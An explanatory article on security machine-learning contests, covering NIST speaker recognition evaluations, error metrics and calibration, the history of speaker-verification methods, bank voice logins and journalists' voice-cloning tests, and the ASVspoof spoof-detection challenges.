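# Shared tasks in security machine learning and their record in deployment

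## What a shared task is and what it means for its results to carry over

A shared task is a research contest in which many teams solve one problem on the same data and an organiser scores them all in the same way. Researchers also call it a challenge or an evaluation. Much of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, has developed around such contests, and security researchers have run their own since the 1990s. These contests have covered speaker verification (checking by voice that speakers are who they claim to be), spam filtering, and the detection of faked voices and faces, network intruders and malicious software. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to try to tell people from programs, have also served as test problems.

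A contest produces error rates and a ranked list of systems. A bank or a mail provider wants to know whether the top-ranked system will stop attackers without turning away customers. The contest results don't fully answer that question, partly because attackers change their methods and test data do not resemble real traffic. A surprising amount of the gap is due to arithmetic and would exist even if attackers never adapted.

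### The parts of a shared task

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, and its rules show the usual parts of a shared task in their usual order. In the plan for the 2024 round (NIST, 2024), the task is to decide whether a known person speaks in a given recording. The system gets a sample of the person's speech and a recording to judge, and each pair is called a trial.

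The organiser first hands out training data. NIST lists the speech collections that every team must use for at least one entry, so that no team can win just by having more data. Teams may add a second entry built on any data they like, provided they describe the data. Teams also receive a development set, which mirrors the test conditions and includes the answers. They then receive the test data without the answers. Each team runs its system on its own computers and uploads a score for every trial, with a higher score meaning stronger evidence that the known person is speaking. NIST forbids teams to listen to the test recordings or to use one trial to help with another, but it has to trust them to comply because the recordings are on their machines. An organiser can avoid relying on trust by keeping a hidden test set, which participants never receive, and running their systems on it.

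A metric fixed in advance reduces each system's scores to a single number, and these numbers determine the ranking. NIST restricts publicity about the ranking. Its report omits the teams' names, a team needs written consent before it publicly compares itself with a named rival, and nobody may advertise a placing. The task ends with a workshop where every team must explain what it built, and NIST bars absent teams from future rounds. A shared task can be small. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 teams from 26 sites.

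### Where the format came from

The format goes back to speech recognition research that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded in the 1980s. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes the first round. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) sent test sentences to two contractors in the last week of February 1987, and the contractors reported their results at a meeting in March. The rules define what counts as a correct sentence and how to count hyphenated words. They also forbid teams to tune a system by running it repeatedly on the test sentences, but they allow so many exceptions, such as comparing grammars or system architectures, that Pallett concedes the result "constitutes training on test material", a problem that critics of benchmarks still complain about today.

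Visitors also went to both contractors to see how the systems performed in use. They read sentences aloud, waiting for each to be recognised before reading the next. The systems got through three to five sentences in half an hour.

According to a talk abstract from the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the shared task format began as a guard against fraud and turned out to be an extraordinarily effective way for researchers to communicate. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues ran a DARPA contest for intrusion detectors in 1998 and planned it to play the same role in security that earlier evaluations had played in speech recognition. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, they write that the speech evaluations had pointed researchers at hard problems, supplied common data and made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. But intrusion detection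 differs from speech recognition in that an intruder, unlike someone dictating a sentence, wants the machine to fail.

### Four senses of carrying over

Progress on a leaderboard can carry over in four separate senses: systems stay as accurate in use, their ranking stays the same in use, companies adopt the method in products, or the harm the task targets decreases.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A team wins a contest on detecting cloned voices with a system that errs on 2% of the test recordings. A bank tries the system on its own phone lines, where the sound is worse, and it errs on 12% of calls, so its accuracy has not carried over. The bank also tries the second- and third-placed systems, which err on 15% and 20% of calls. The ranking has carried over, and the bank buys the winner for that reason. The method is now in a product, although its error rate is six times what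 the contest measured. A year later, the bank's fraud losses are unchanged because the fraudsters have switched from the telephone to the bank's web chat.

There is some evidence that rankings carry over to new data better than accuracy figures do. Moritz Hardt summarizes it in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares its title with his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers took the main image classifiers developed on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and retrained them from scratch on noisy web images chosen to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The classifiers ranked in the same order, but their accuracies do not replicate even between similar datasets.

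That result comes from photographs, which nobody had selected to defeat the classifiers. Hardt adds that the stability does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now used for language models. In security, the stability of a ranking therefore has to be checked in each case. Even a stable ranking does not show whether the best system is good enough to deploy.

### Two errors and one threshold

Most detectors in these contests output a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold that turns scores into decisions. If high scores mean "genuine", the system accepts everything above the threshold and rejects everything below it. A missed attack is an attack, impostor or malicious item that the system accepts, and a false alarm is a genuine user or harmless item that it rejects. Raising the threshold gives fewer missed attacks but more false alarms.

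Some papers use these names the other way round. Speech researchers tend to treat the genuine speaker as the thing to detect. The organisers' plan for *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), one of a series of contests on faked speech, therefore counts a rejected genuine recording as a "miss" and an accepted fake as a "false alarm". *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) keeps that usage, and NIST's plan for a 2020 contest on telephone speech equates a "missed detection" with a false rejection. But *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025), also about faked speech, treats the fake as the thing to detect. Intrusion researchers treat the intrusion the same way, as in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999).

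| Source | Name for a missed attack | Name for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | false alarm | miss |
| NIST | false alarm | missed detection, false reject |
| *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* | false negative | false positive |
| Axelsson | false negative | false alarm, false positive |

Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. In voice research, "FAR" means false acceptance rate, the rate of missed attacks, while in network research it means false alarm rate.

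To compare systems with one number, many contests have used the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false alarms are equally frequent. With $P_{\text{missed}}(\tau)$ for the share of attacks that get through at threshold $\tau$, and $P_{\text{false}}(\tau)$ for the share of genuine items rejected, the scorer looks for the threshold at which the two are closest and averages them:

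$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau}\,\bigl|P_{\text{missed}}(\tau)-P_{\text{false}}(\tau)\bigr|,\qquad \text{EER}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P_{\text{missed}}(\tau^{*})+P_{\text{false}}(\tau^{*})\bigr]$$

The EER is easy to explain and needs no assumptions about the application. That is also what is wrong with it, since hardly any application wants the two rates to be equal. The decision cost puts the application back in. It is a weighted sum of the two error rates, in which $\pi$ stands for the base rate, the share of all cases that are attacks:

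$$C(\tau)=C_{\text{missed}}\cdot\pi\cdot P_{\text{missed}}(\tau)+C_{\text{false}}\cdot(1-\pi)\cdot P_{\text{false}}(\tau)$$

Wang and colleagues replaced the EER with a cost of this kind as the main metric for stand-alone detectors in ASVspoof 5. They assumed that 5% of recordings are attacks and that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm. After rescaling, the cost is the missed-attack rate plus 1.9 times the false-alarm rate. For speaker recognition, NIST treats both errors as equally bad but assumes that the person in question is present in only 1 trial in 100, or 1 in 200. The rate of accepting the wrong person therefore counts 99 or 199 times as much as the rate of rejecting the right one. Those weights suit a search through a large set of recordings better than a bank's phone line, where most callers are who they say they are.

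### A million calls

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine calls. It therefore catches 90 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Of the 10,089 alarms, fewer than 1 in 100 are attacks.

Suppose the same detector has an EER of 5%, and the bank sets the threshold at the EER point because the published results report that figure.

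| | 90% caught, 1% false alarms | Threshold at the 5% EER |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 90 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 5 |
| Genuine callers flagged | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Real attacks among alarms | 1 in 112 | 1 in 527 |

The bank has stopped five more attacks and flagged about 40,000 more customers. On cost alone, the change is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs at least about 8,000 times as much as a false alarm. Even the first threshold looks poor under the ASVspoof 5 costs at the bank's base rate of 1 in 10,000. Ten missed attacks at 10 units each and 9,999 false alarms at 1 unit each cost 10,099 units in total, whereas with no detector the 100 attacks would cost 1,000. A real bank might well set the cost of a missed attack at more than ten times that of a false alarm (the first threshold breaks even at about 111 times), and it can reduce the cost of false alarms by asking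 flagged callers one more question instead of hanging up. The EER does not take into account the base rate or the costs of the two kinds of error.

Axelsson made the argument for intrusion detection in 1999. He imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 records, and about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. The detection rate matters much less. If it drops from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real. Axelsson thought that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all, and Lippmann and colleagues judged an intrusion detector nearly unusable once false alarms ran above the hundreds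 per day.

The warning still seems to apply. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception reaching 1 in 1,000.

### Thresholds that someone has to fix in advance

The EER also relies on a threshold that the scorer finds after looking at the answers. So does the minimum decision cost, which is the lowest cost that any threshold gives on the test data. An operator has to pick a threshold before the calls come in, and whether that works depends on calibration, which is how well the scores support a threshold fixed in advance.

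The usual way to calibrate scores is to make each one a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording is if the speaker is genuine than if not. If the scores are accurate log-likelihood ratios, the best threshold depends only on the error costs and the base rate. With equal costs and a genuine speaker in 1 trial in 100, the best threshold is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. The organiser can then compute the actual cost at that threshold and compare it with the minimum.

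McLaren, Ferrer and colleagues report in *The 2016 Speakers in the Wild Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that two of the 11 teams had nearly the same equal error rate (EER), 16.6% and 17.3%. At the fixed threshold, however, one had a detection cost of 0.92 and the other 1.60, on a scale where rejecting every speaker without listening scores 1.00. The team at 1.60 had not calibrated its scores. With the best threshold for its system, its cost would have been 0.95. Most of the other teams had actual costs very close to their minimum, but they had, and used, development data that matched the test data well.

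Without matching data, performance can fall much further. In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested a leading detector of faked speech that was trained on data from the 2019 ASVspoof contest, where its EER was 0.21%. They fixed its threshold on the contest data, then ran it on In-the-Wild, a collection of 31,779 genuine and faked recordings from outside the contest. At that threshold, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and let through 0.3% of the fakes. Its EER on the new recordings was 11.2%, which alone would suggest a weakened but usable system.

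They also prove why this fault cannot change the EER. The EER depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting or stretching them all by any rule that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. A repair that moves the scores back to the range the threshold was set for therefore doesn't change the EER either.

One such repair, which needs no labelled data, treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then fits a new threshold between them. It cut the share of genuine speech rejected on In-the-Wild from 78.7% to 47.3%. But the new threshold still depends on the base rate. On a second test set, where 96% of recordings were fake, both quarters were mostly fakes, and the repaired detector accepted every fake. Zhou and Wang audited a single detector, so the sizes of these effects may not be typical, but the proof holds for any system.

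The organiser decides whether calibration affects a team's rank. NIST ranks by actual cost. Wang and colleagues ranked by minimum cost and only encouraged teams to submit calibrated scores, so a team did not lose rank if its system would have failed at any threshold fixed in advance.

### What sets security tasks apart

Ordinary machine learning contests also have trouble with thresholds and mismatched data, but security adds an adaptive attacker, who learns how the defence behaves and changes method. The attacks in a test set stay fixed once the organiser freezes it, so an error rate measured on them describes only attackers from that time who were not targeting the system under test. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that more than half at least partly failed to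 account adequately for what an attacker might do to the learning system itself.

Attacks are also rare, and contests can hardly reproduce that, because an organiser needs many attacks of many kinds to measure how many get through. The main test set of ASVspoof 5 holds 542,086 fakes and 138,688 genuine recordings, so about 80% of it is attacks, while the contest's own cost formula assumes 5%. This mixture does not distort the two error rates, because each is a share of its own class. But it doesn't show how few alarms would be real, and it limits what the contest can measure. At Axelsson's required rate of 1 false alarm in 100,000, a detector would make one or two errors on all the genuine recordings, too few to tell a good system from a lucky one.

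Finally, field data are secret. Banks do not release recordings of their customers, and Lippmann and colleagues gave up on real network traffic because releasing it would have exposed private information and compromised security. Organisers therefore simulate data or collect what they can get. Arp and colleagues found that 90% of the papers they reviewed used data that, at least in part, did not properly represent the real problem. Models trained on substitute data can also learn shortcuts, which are accidental features of a dataset that predict the label but have nothing to do with the threat. For example, if most attacks in a dataset come from one region of the network, a model can score well by learning that region's addresses.

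### What evidence there is from deployment

The same secrecy limits what anyone can learn after the contest. Researchers can check accuracy and ranking on recordings that nobody made for a contest, such as those gathered from public media for In-the-Wild and Speakers in the Wild. But these recordings include no customers and no attacker responding to the detector. Tests in live use are scarcer. Arp and colleagues found that more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed relied, at least in part, on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits. They then wrote to 135 of the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 92% agreed that this practice was common in the field, though those who replied were probably more worried about it than the rest.

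Adoption is also hard to observe, even though products are public. NIST's anonymous charts and its ban on advertising make it hard to follow a ranked system into a product. Companies choose which of their methods and figures to disclose, and they have more reason to announce a working detector than a withdrawn one. Negative evidence does appear in general statements by researchers. For example, *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* describes the adoption of machine learning in real intrusion detection products as poor, after decades of published results.

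Operators notice false alarms because rejected customers complain, but they probably undercount missed attacks. A missed attack looks like an ordinary call until the victim reports a loss, and some victims never do. Figures for harm only partly avoid this problem. Losses can also fall for reasons other than the detector, such as the bank changing another check in the same year or attackers moving to an easier bank.

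## Speaker verification from the NIST evaluations to telephone banking

NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996, and banks have let customers log in by voice since the 2010s. NIST's series page, *Speaker Recognition*, lists the aims of the evaluations as advancing the field, measuring how good current systems are and identifying the algorithms worth pursuing. The listed aims do not include certifying systems as secure enough to protect bank accounts.

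### One trial

A trial in the 2024 evaluation begins with enrolment. The system receives 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech from a known person, taken from a phone call or the soundtrack of a video, and reduces it to a few hundred numbers that describe the voice. It does the same with a second recording containing 5 to 60 seconds of speech, then compares the two sets of numbers and outputs a log-likelihood ratio.

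The impostors in these trials are other people from the same collection, always of the same sex as the enrolled speaker. For the 2024 evaluation, the collectors recruited people who phoned friends and relatives in Tunisian Arabic, French or English and filmed themselves talking. The plan doesn't require anyone to imitate another speaker, so these are what biometrics researchers call zero-effort impostors. Impostor trials are easy to produce in bulk because any two people of the same sex in the collection can make one. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports about 132,000 same-person trials and 5.9 million different-person trials from only 182 people.

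To score a system, NIST adds the share of genuine speakers rejected to the share of impostors accepted, with a weight $\beta$ on the second:

$$C=P_{\text{rejected}}+\beta\,P_{\text{accepted}},\qquad \beta=\frac{C_{\text{accepted}}}{C_{\text{rejected}}}\cdot\frac{1-P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{target}}}$$

The subscripts name the two errors, rejecting a genuine speaker (NIST's "miss") and accepting an impostor (NIST's "false alarm"). $P_{\text{target}}$ is the assumed share of trials in which the speaker is genuine. If that share is 1 in 100, false alarms get a weight of 99, so a system that rejects 20% of genuine speakers and accepts 1 impostor in 1,000 scores 0.20 + 0.099, or about 0.30. A system that rejects everyone scores 1.00. In 2021, NIST averaged this score with a second one that used a weight of 19. In 2024, it replaced the 19 with 199, which penalized accepting an impostor much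 more heavily.

NIST also computes the detection cost separately for men and women, for matched and mismatched languages, and for matched and mismatched sources, then averages the groups. Without that step, women would have dominated the 2021 result, since they supplied 78% of the scored same-person trials.

### Harder tests

The early evaluations used American telephone calls, and the telephone itself caused much of the difficulty. Doddington, Przybocki and colleagues list handset type, background noise and the pitch of the voice among the factors that affected results in 1998 (*NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, 2000). NIST has since added new difficulties as systems got better at handling the old ones. The history up to 2018 in this table comes from *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT* (Matějka, Plchot and colleagues, 2020), by a group at Brno University of Technology that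 has entered the evaluations since 2006.

| Year | Speech in the test | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Mostly English calls, about 140 seconds of speech | Some Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish |
| 2010 | English calls, about 140 seconds | Back to one language |
| 2016 | Cantonese and Tagalog calls, about 35 seconds in the Cantonese part | First calls recorded outside the US |
| 2018 | Tunisian Arabic calls, about 35 seconds | Sound from amateur online videos added |
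| 2021 | Cantonese, English and Mandarin, 10 to 60 seconds | Enrolment in one language or medium, test in another |
| 2024 | Tunisian Arabic, French and English, 5 to 60 seconds | Shorter enrolment, several speakers in some recordings |

In 2019, NIST first ran a track that combined audio and video, so that systems could use faces as well as voices. In 2021, the best systems made far fewer errors with both than with either alone. Using both helps with video archives but not with telephone banking, where the bank has only the customer's voice.

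Since August 2020, NIST has also run a permanent contest on telephone speech with a public leaderboard. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency guarded it against tuning. The leaderboard scores come from about 30% of the speakers, and teams do not know which trials count towards them. For more than a year, NIST also concealed which speech collections the recordings came from. But each team could submit three times a day, and by December 2021 the teams had made more than 4,400 submissions. NIST also published results on the other 70% from time to time, so small gains late in such a contest deserve some suspicion.

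Rankings of closely matched teams can be unreliable too. For the 2021 evaluation, Sadjadi and colleagues resampled the speakers 1,000 times to see how much each team's result depended on which speakers were in the test. The winner's lead in the audio track was statistically significant, but the differences among the next three teams were not.

### What each method fixed

A recording contains the speaker's voice along with traces of the handset, the line and the room. In a May 2025 lecture, *Speaker Recognition*, Plchot called variation in these traces the largest challenge to practical use. Most of the methods that have led the field can be understood as better ways of reducing its effect.

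In 2006, the usual starting point was the Gaussian mixture model, which describes the sounds of speech with many overlapping bell curves (2,048 in the Brno group's version). Engineers first fit the curves to a large crowd of speakers, which gives a background model of speech in general. To enrol someone, they shift the centre $\mu$ of each curve towards that person's recording:

$$\mu_{\text{speaker}}=\gamma\,\mu_{\text{recording}}+(1-\gamma)\,\mu_{\text{background}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{n}{n+r}$$

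Here $n$ is the amount of the person's speech that falls under the curve, and $r$ is a constant, usually between 10 and 19. A curve moves most of the way if it has plenty of data and not at all if it has none. The score for a new recording is how much better the shifted model fits it than the background model does. A different handset also shifts the curves, so the system can mistake a customer with a new phone for someone else.

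Factor analysis dealt with this. Engineers compared recordings of the same people over different lines, found the directions in which the centres tended to move, and discounted movement in those directions. Niko Brümmer, an engineer at the South African company Spescom DataVoice, entered a system of this kind in 2004. Matějka and colleagues recall that it performed very well but went largely unnoticed because it was not part of a top-ranked entry. In 2006, the method was part of a successful entry, and it became the standard. By 2008, the leading version, joint factor analysis, also modelled the directions in which speakers differ, and so split each recording into a speaker part and a channel part.

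Najim Dehak, a researcher who worked on the method, found that the part meant to capture only the channel still contained a good deal of information about who was speaking. He developed the i-vector, which initially keeps speaker and channel information together. It compresses the curve centres, about 120,000 numbers in the Brno setup, into 600, and a second, smaller model then separates speaker from channel. The compression step can learn from recordings without speaker labels, and the short vectors are quick to compare. They were convenient enough that NIST built a separate contest around ready-made i-vectors in 2014.

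The x-vector, which became the standard around 2018, comes from a neural network trained to identify which of several thousand speakers is talking. After training, engineers discard the layer that identifies speakers and use 512 numbers from an earlier layer as the x-vector. The training data includes copies of each recording with added noise, music, babble or echo, so that the network learns to ignore them. The drawback is that training requires labelled speech from thousands of people. Current systems mostly use larger networks of the same general kind.

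### Rerunning the past

The tests and the methods changed together, so published results cannot show how much each contributed. Matějka and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by rebuilding the main methods, training each on the data that teams could have had before a given evaluation, and running it on that year's telephone test.

Newer methods were usually more accurate. X-vectors alone beat the 11-system combination that the group and its partners had submitted in 2006, as well as the group's 2008 entry. The exception was the 2004 test, where x-vectors did worse than the older methods apart from the plain Gaussian mixture. They probably had too little training speech, and it was all in English while the test had five languages. On the 2008 and 2010 tests, i-vectors performed about as well as joint factor analysis, so the switch to i-vectors around 2010 brought more convenience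 than accuracy, at least on telephone speech.

The 2010 test also shows how results on a benchmark can overstate progress after repeated use. The best published equal error rates (EERs) on its main telephone condition eventually fell below 1%. Matějka and colleagues attribute this partly to over-tuning of both the models' settings and the choice of training data. Their rebuilt systems, without special tuning, did about as well as the entries had in 2010.

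To check whether the tests had become harder, the group trained every method on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews from YouTube that is independent of NIST, and tested the trained systems on each year's evaluation. Error rates generally rose over the years, although those of x-vectors stayed fairly flat until 2010. The group cites shorter recordings, other languages and foreign telephone networks as reasons. VoxCeleb is mostly English, though, so part of the rise comes from the tests becoming less like the training data.

 

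The group gives exact error rates in a companion paper on two tests from outside NIST. One is Speakers in the Wild. The other, VOiCES, consists of read speech that its makers replayed through loudspeakers in noisy, echoing rooms. These are some of the EERs that Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of BUT Submission in Far-Field Scenarios of VOiCES 2019 Challenge*, report:

| Method | Training speech | Sampling rate | Speakers in the Wild | VOiCES |
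|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vectors | NIST telephone calls | 8 kHz | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| i-vectors | VoxCeleb | 8 kHz | 5.87% | 15.2% |
| x-vectors | VoxCeleb | 8 kHz | 2.73% | 9.87% |
| x-vectors | VoxCeleb | 16 kHz | 1.90% | 6.04% |

On Speakers in the Wild, training the same method on better-matched speech roughly halved the error, and the new method halved it again. The result in the last row requires a wider band of sound than a traditional telephone line carries, so a bank would not get that improvement from ordinary calls.

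The group's full 2016 entry had an EER of 5.85% on Speakers in the Wild, and its 2019 entry had 1.65%. The same two entries scored 12.6% and 4.86% on VOiCES, so the improvement held on a second test. But the 2019 entry's error on the VOiCES test was nearly five times its 1.04% on the development data, which the team had used to calibrate and combine its systems. The test was harder, which explains part of the increase, since the 2016 entry's error also rose, by a factor of 1.8. Tuning on the development data probably explains some of the rest.

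### A solved benchmark and an unsolved telephone

VoxCeleb became a contest in its own right, with an annual challenge from 2019 to 2023. Plchot's 2025 lecture describes its original test list as "essentially solved", with EERs well below 1%. Telephone speech is another matter. Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, tested four networks on both VoxCeleb and the 2024 NIST data:

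| Network and training audio | VoxCeleb EER | NIST 2024 EER | NIST 2024 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimAM-ResNet100, video sound | 0.76% | 8.06% | 0.634 |
| SimAM-ResNet34, video sound | 1.11% | 8.10% | 0.611 |
| ResNet152, video sound plus simulated telephone | 1.65% | 7.53% | 0.582 |
| ResNet152, simulated telephone only | 2.42% | 7.59% | 0.562 |

The best network on VoxCeleb made errors ten times as often on the NIST data, and ranking the four networks by NIST's cost metric exactly reverses their VoxCeleb order. The comparison is small and imperfect, because the team gave each network extra training on telephone calls before the NIST test but not before the VoxCeleb test. Still, another design, ReDimNet, showed a similar pattern. It had led on VoxCeleb but had the highest cost of the four systems that the team trained only on NIST's prescribed data.

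Image classifiers kept their ranking when researchers tested them on new photographs. The same seems to hold in speaker recognition for large advances, such as the move from i-vectors to x-vectors, which improved results on several tests. Rankings of rival networks within one generation are much less dependable, and a buyer would consult those rankings when choosing between current products.

With longer training segments, the team's best network reached an equal error rate of 6.47% and a detection cost of 0.491, about half the detection cost of rejecting everyone. A bank's task is easier in some ways, because its customers usually enrol and call back in the same language and over the same kind of line.

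### From evaluation teams to products

Speech technology vendors have been on the evaluation teams throughout. The Brno group's partners included Spescom DataVoice in 2006, Agnitio in 2010 and 2016, and Nuance and Omilia in 2018. According to the group's history, Brümmer worked at three of these firms in turn, and the group still uses his methods for calibrating and combining scores. Barahona and colleagues include employees of Omilia and of Phonexia, a Czech vendor. In 2021, companies led 10 of the 15 teams.

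This is good evidence that the methods reached the firms, because the same people worked on both. It is weaker evidence about any particular product, since a team list does not show which model a bank's phone line uses. Vendors also have their own data, and the contests can only partly measure its effect. Some teams in 2021 trained on private collections with more than 200,000 speakers, while NIST's main telephone collection has 6,867. The open track, which allowed such data, brought only slight gains that year, but Greenberg and colleagues found significant gains from unrestricted data in 2024.

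### At the bank

A customer enrols by repeating a phrase such as "my voice is my password" a few times. On later calls, the customer gives identifying details and says the phrase again. If the voice-match score is above the bank's threshold, the bank accepts the caller. If it isn't, the bank can ask for another attempt, ask for a PIN or answers to security questions, or pass the caller to an employee.

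NIST trials use free conversation, but the bank knows which words to expect, and Plchot notes that this can improve accuracy. The bank also chooses its own threshold. In his lecture, Plchot says bank transfers need a strict threshold because letting in a stranger is the worse error, while a police search for a suspect's calls needs a lenient one.

NIST counts errors per trial, but an attacker can call the bank repeatedly. If an impostor has a 1% chance of being accepted on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of being accepted at least once in eight attempts is $1-0.99^{8}$, or about 8%. Real attempts by one person are not independent, and someone practising an imitation may improve.

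In May 2017, the BBC technology programme *Click* tested HSBC's Voice ID, which used Nuance's technology. The reporter Dan Simmons set up an account, and his non-identical twin Joe tried to get into it by imitating his voice. Joe failed seven times and succeeded on the eighth. He could see balances and recent transactions but could not withdraw money. HSBC replied that Voice ID had significantly reduced fraud and was more secure than PINs and passwords.

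In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a journalist at *Vice*, cloned his own voice with a commercial service from ElevenLabs and played the clips over the phone to Lloyds Bank. After some failures and adjustments, the clone passed the voice check. The only other check was his date of birth, and he then got access to his balance and a list of transactions. In November 2024, the BBC's Shari Vahl did much the same with her own accounts at Santander and Halifax. All these tests involved a handful of cooperative account holders, so they prove that the attack is possible but don't measure its success rate.

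Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that it was "crazy" for banks to still accept a voiceprint for moving large sums. OpenAI has built voice-cloning technology, and Altman co-founded World, which offers proof of identity through iris scans, so he has commercial interests on both sides of the question. But OpenAI had already recommended in 2024 that banks phase out voice authentication, and the journalists' tests support his claim.

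Officials have mostly responded with questions and general advice. In May 2023, Sherrod Brown, then chair of the US Senate Banking Committee, wrote to several large banks and brokers to ask how they protected voice logins from cloning. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned institutions about deepfake fraud and recommended multi-factor authentication.

NIST's digital identity guidelines, revised in 2025 as SP 800-63-4, allow biometrics for authentication only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a registered device, and require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better. A login that relies only on a voice and a date of birth does not qualify. The guidelines also note that biometric traits are not secrets and that the false match rate does not account for spoofing. They govern US federal services and do not bind banks.

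### Whether the evaluation failed

That last point largely explains why the result at Lloyds was possible after decades of progress. The NIST evaluations measured how often a system confuses one ordinary speaker with another, and the methods became much better at avoiding that error. A cloned voice is a different problem because it copies the features that the system uses to identify a speaker. A system that is better at recognising those features may therefore be more likely to accept a good copy.

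Researchers knew about the omission. In his lecture, Plchot cites a 1972 list of desirable properties for voice features that includes resistance to mimicry, and he notes that no features have all the properties. The fault therefore lies mainly in treating an error rate for zero-effort impostors as a measure of security.

The twin test is a less clear case. Joe Simmons was imitating his brother, which no NIST trial includes, but he also started with a similar voice and had unlimited patience. An error rate averaged over millions of random pairs of speakers is a poor guide to the rate for the most similar pairs, such as an attacker and victim from the same family. The charge of failure is stronger for VoxCeleb, because anyone who used its error rates to predict performance on the telephone would have been badly wrong even about honest callers.

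Banks and vendors answer that voice is only one signal among several. Lloyds described Voice ID as an optional part of a layered approach that was safer than security questions alone. A bank can also check the calling number, the device and the customer's habits, and can require more proof before moving money. This defence is reasonable, and the journalists did not test those later checks. It is weaker where the voice check alone gives access to balances and transactions, which a fraudster can use to sound convincing on the next call.

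The closest available evidence on harm comes from HSBC, which said in 2021 that Voice ID had stopped £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year. The figure is self-reported, has no comparison group and predates cheap voice cloning. It is still a reminder that many fraudsters made no serious effort to imitate anyone, and the NIST error rates were relevant to those attempts.

In *Speaker Recognition*, a talk given in November 2024, Plchot judged that the prospects of voice for online verification "are diminishing", though he expected speaker recognition to remain useful in law enforcement. For high-risk access, he recommended combining it with other biometrics and a spoof detector. In the latest ASVspoof contest, spoof detection had cut the decision cost under attack from about 0.7 to about 0.1. He warned that a well-prepared attacker would probably still succeed against a public figure,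 and he compared spoof detectors to antivirus software, which needs constant updates.

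## Detecting synthetic and replayed speech in the ASVspoof challenges

The ASVspoof contests deal with attackers who try to sound like someone else, whereas the impostors in the NIST evaluations make no attempt to. The series grew out of a special session at the 2013 Interspeech conference, and contests were held in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024. The latest is called ASVspoof 5. The main task is to build a spoof detector, which takes a single recording and scores how likely the speech is to be genuine.

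The contests have used four types of attack. Text-to-speech systems generate speech in the victim's voice from written text. Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. In a replay attack, the attacker plays a recording of the victim through a loudspeaker. Adversarial attacks alter the audio to mislead the spoof detector, the speaker verification system or both.

People are not good at detecting synthetic speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes a large experiment in which listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time. In another, listeners mistook voice clones from a commercial system for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

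### The editions

| Edition | Attacks | Genuine speech | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion | About 100 speakers in a studio | EER |
| 2017 | Replay | 42 speakers | EER |
| 2019 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion, now with neural networks; replay as a separate test | About 100 speakers in a studio; 106 in the replay test | Tandem decision cost |
| 2021 | More varied fakes, with telephone transmission and compression | Mostly the same studio speakers | Tandem decision cost; EER for stand-alone deepfake detection |
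| ASVspoof 5 | 32 algorithms, including adversarial attacks | About 2,000 volunteers reading audiobooks | Decision cost |

The tandem detection cost function measures the errors of a spoof detector and a speaker verification system working together. The organisers supply the verification system, so teams compete only on the detector.

Recent detectors make very few errors on the early ASVspoof tests of synthetic speech. In *ML-ITW* (2026), Li, Xue and colleagues report an equal error rate (EER) of 0.15% on the 2019 test for a detector built on a large pretrained speech model. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri report an EER of 0.43% on the 2015 test for a similar detector, which they trained at Intel on the 2019 data.

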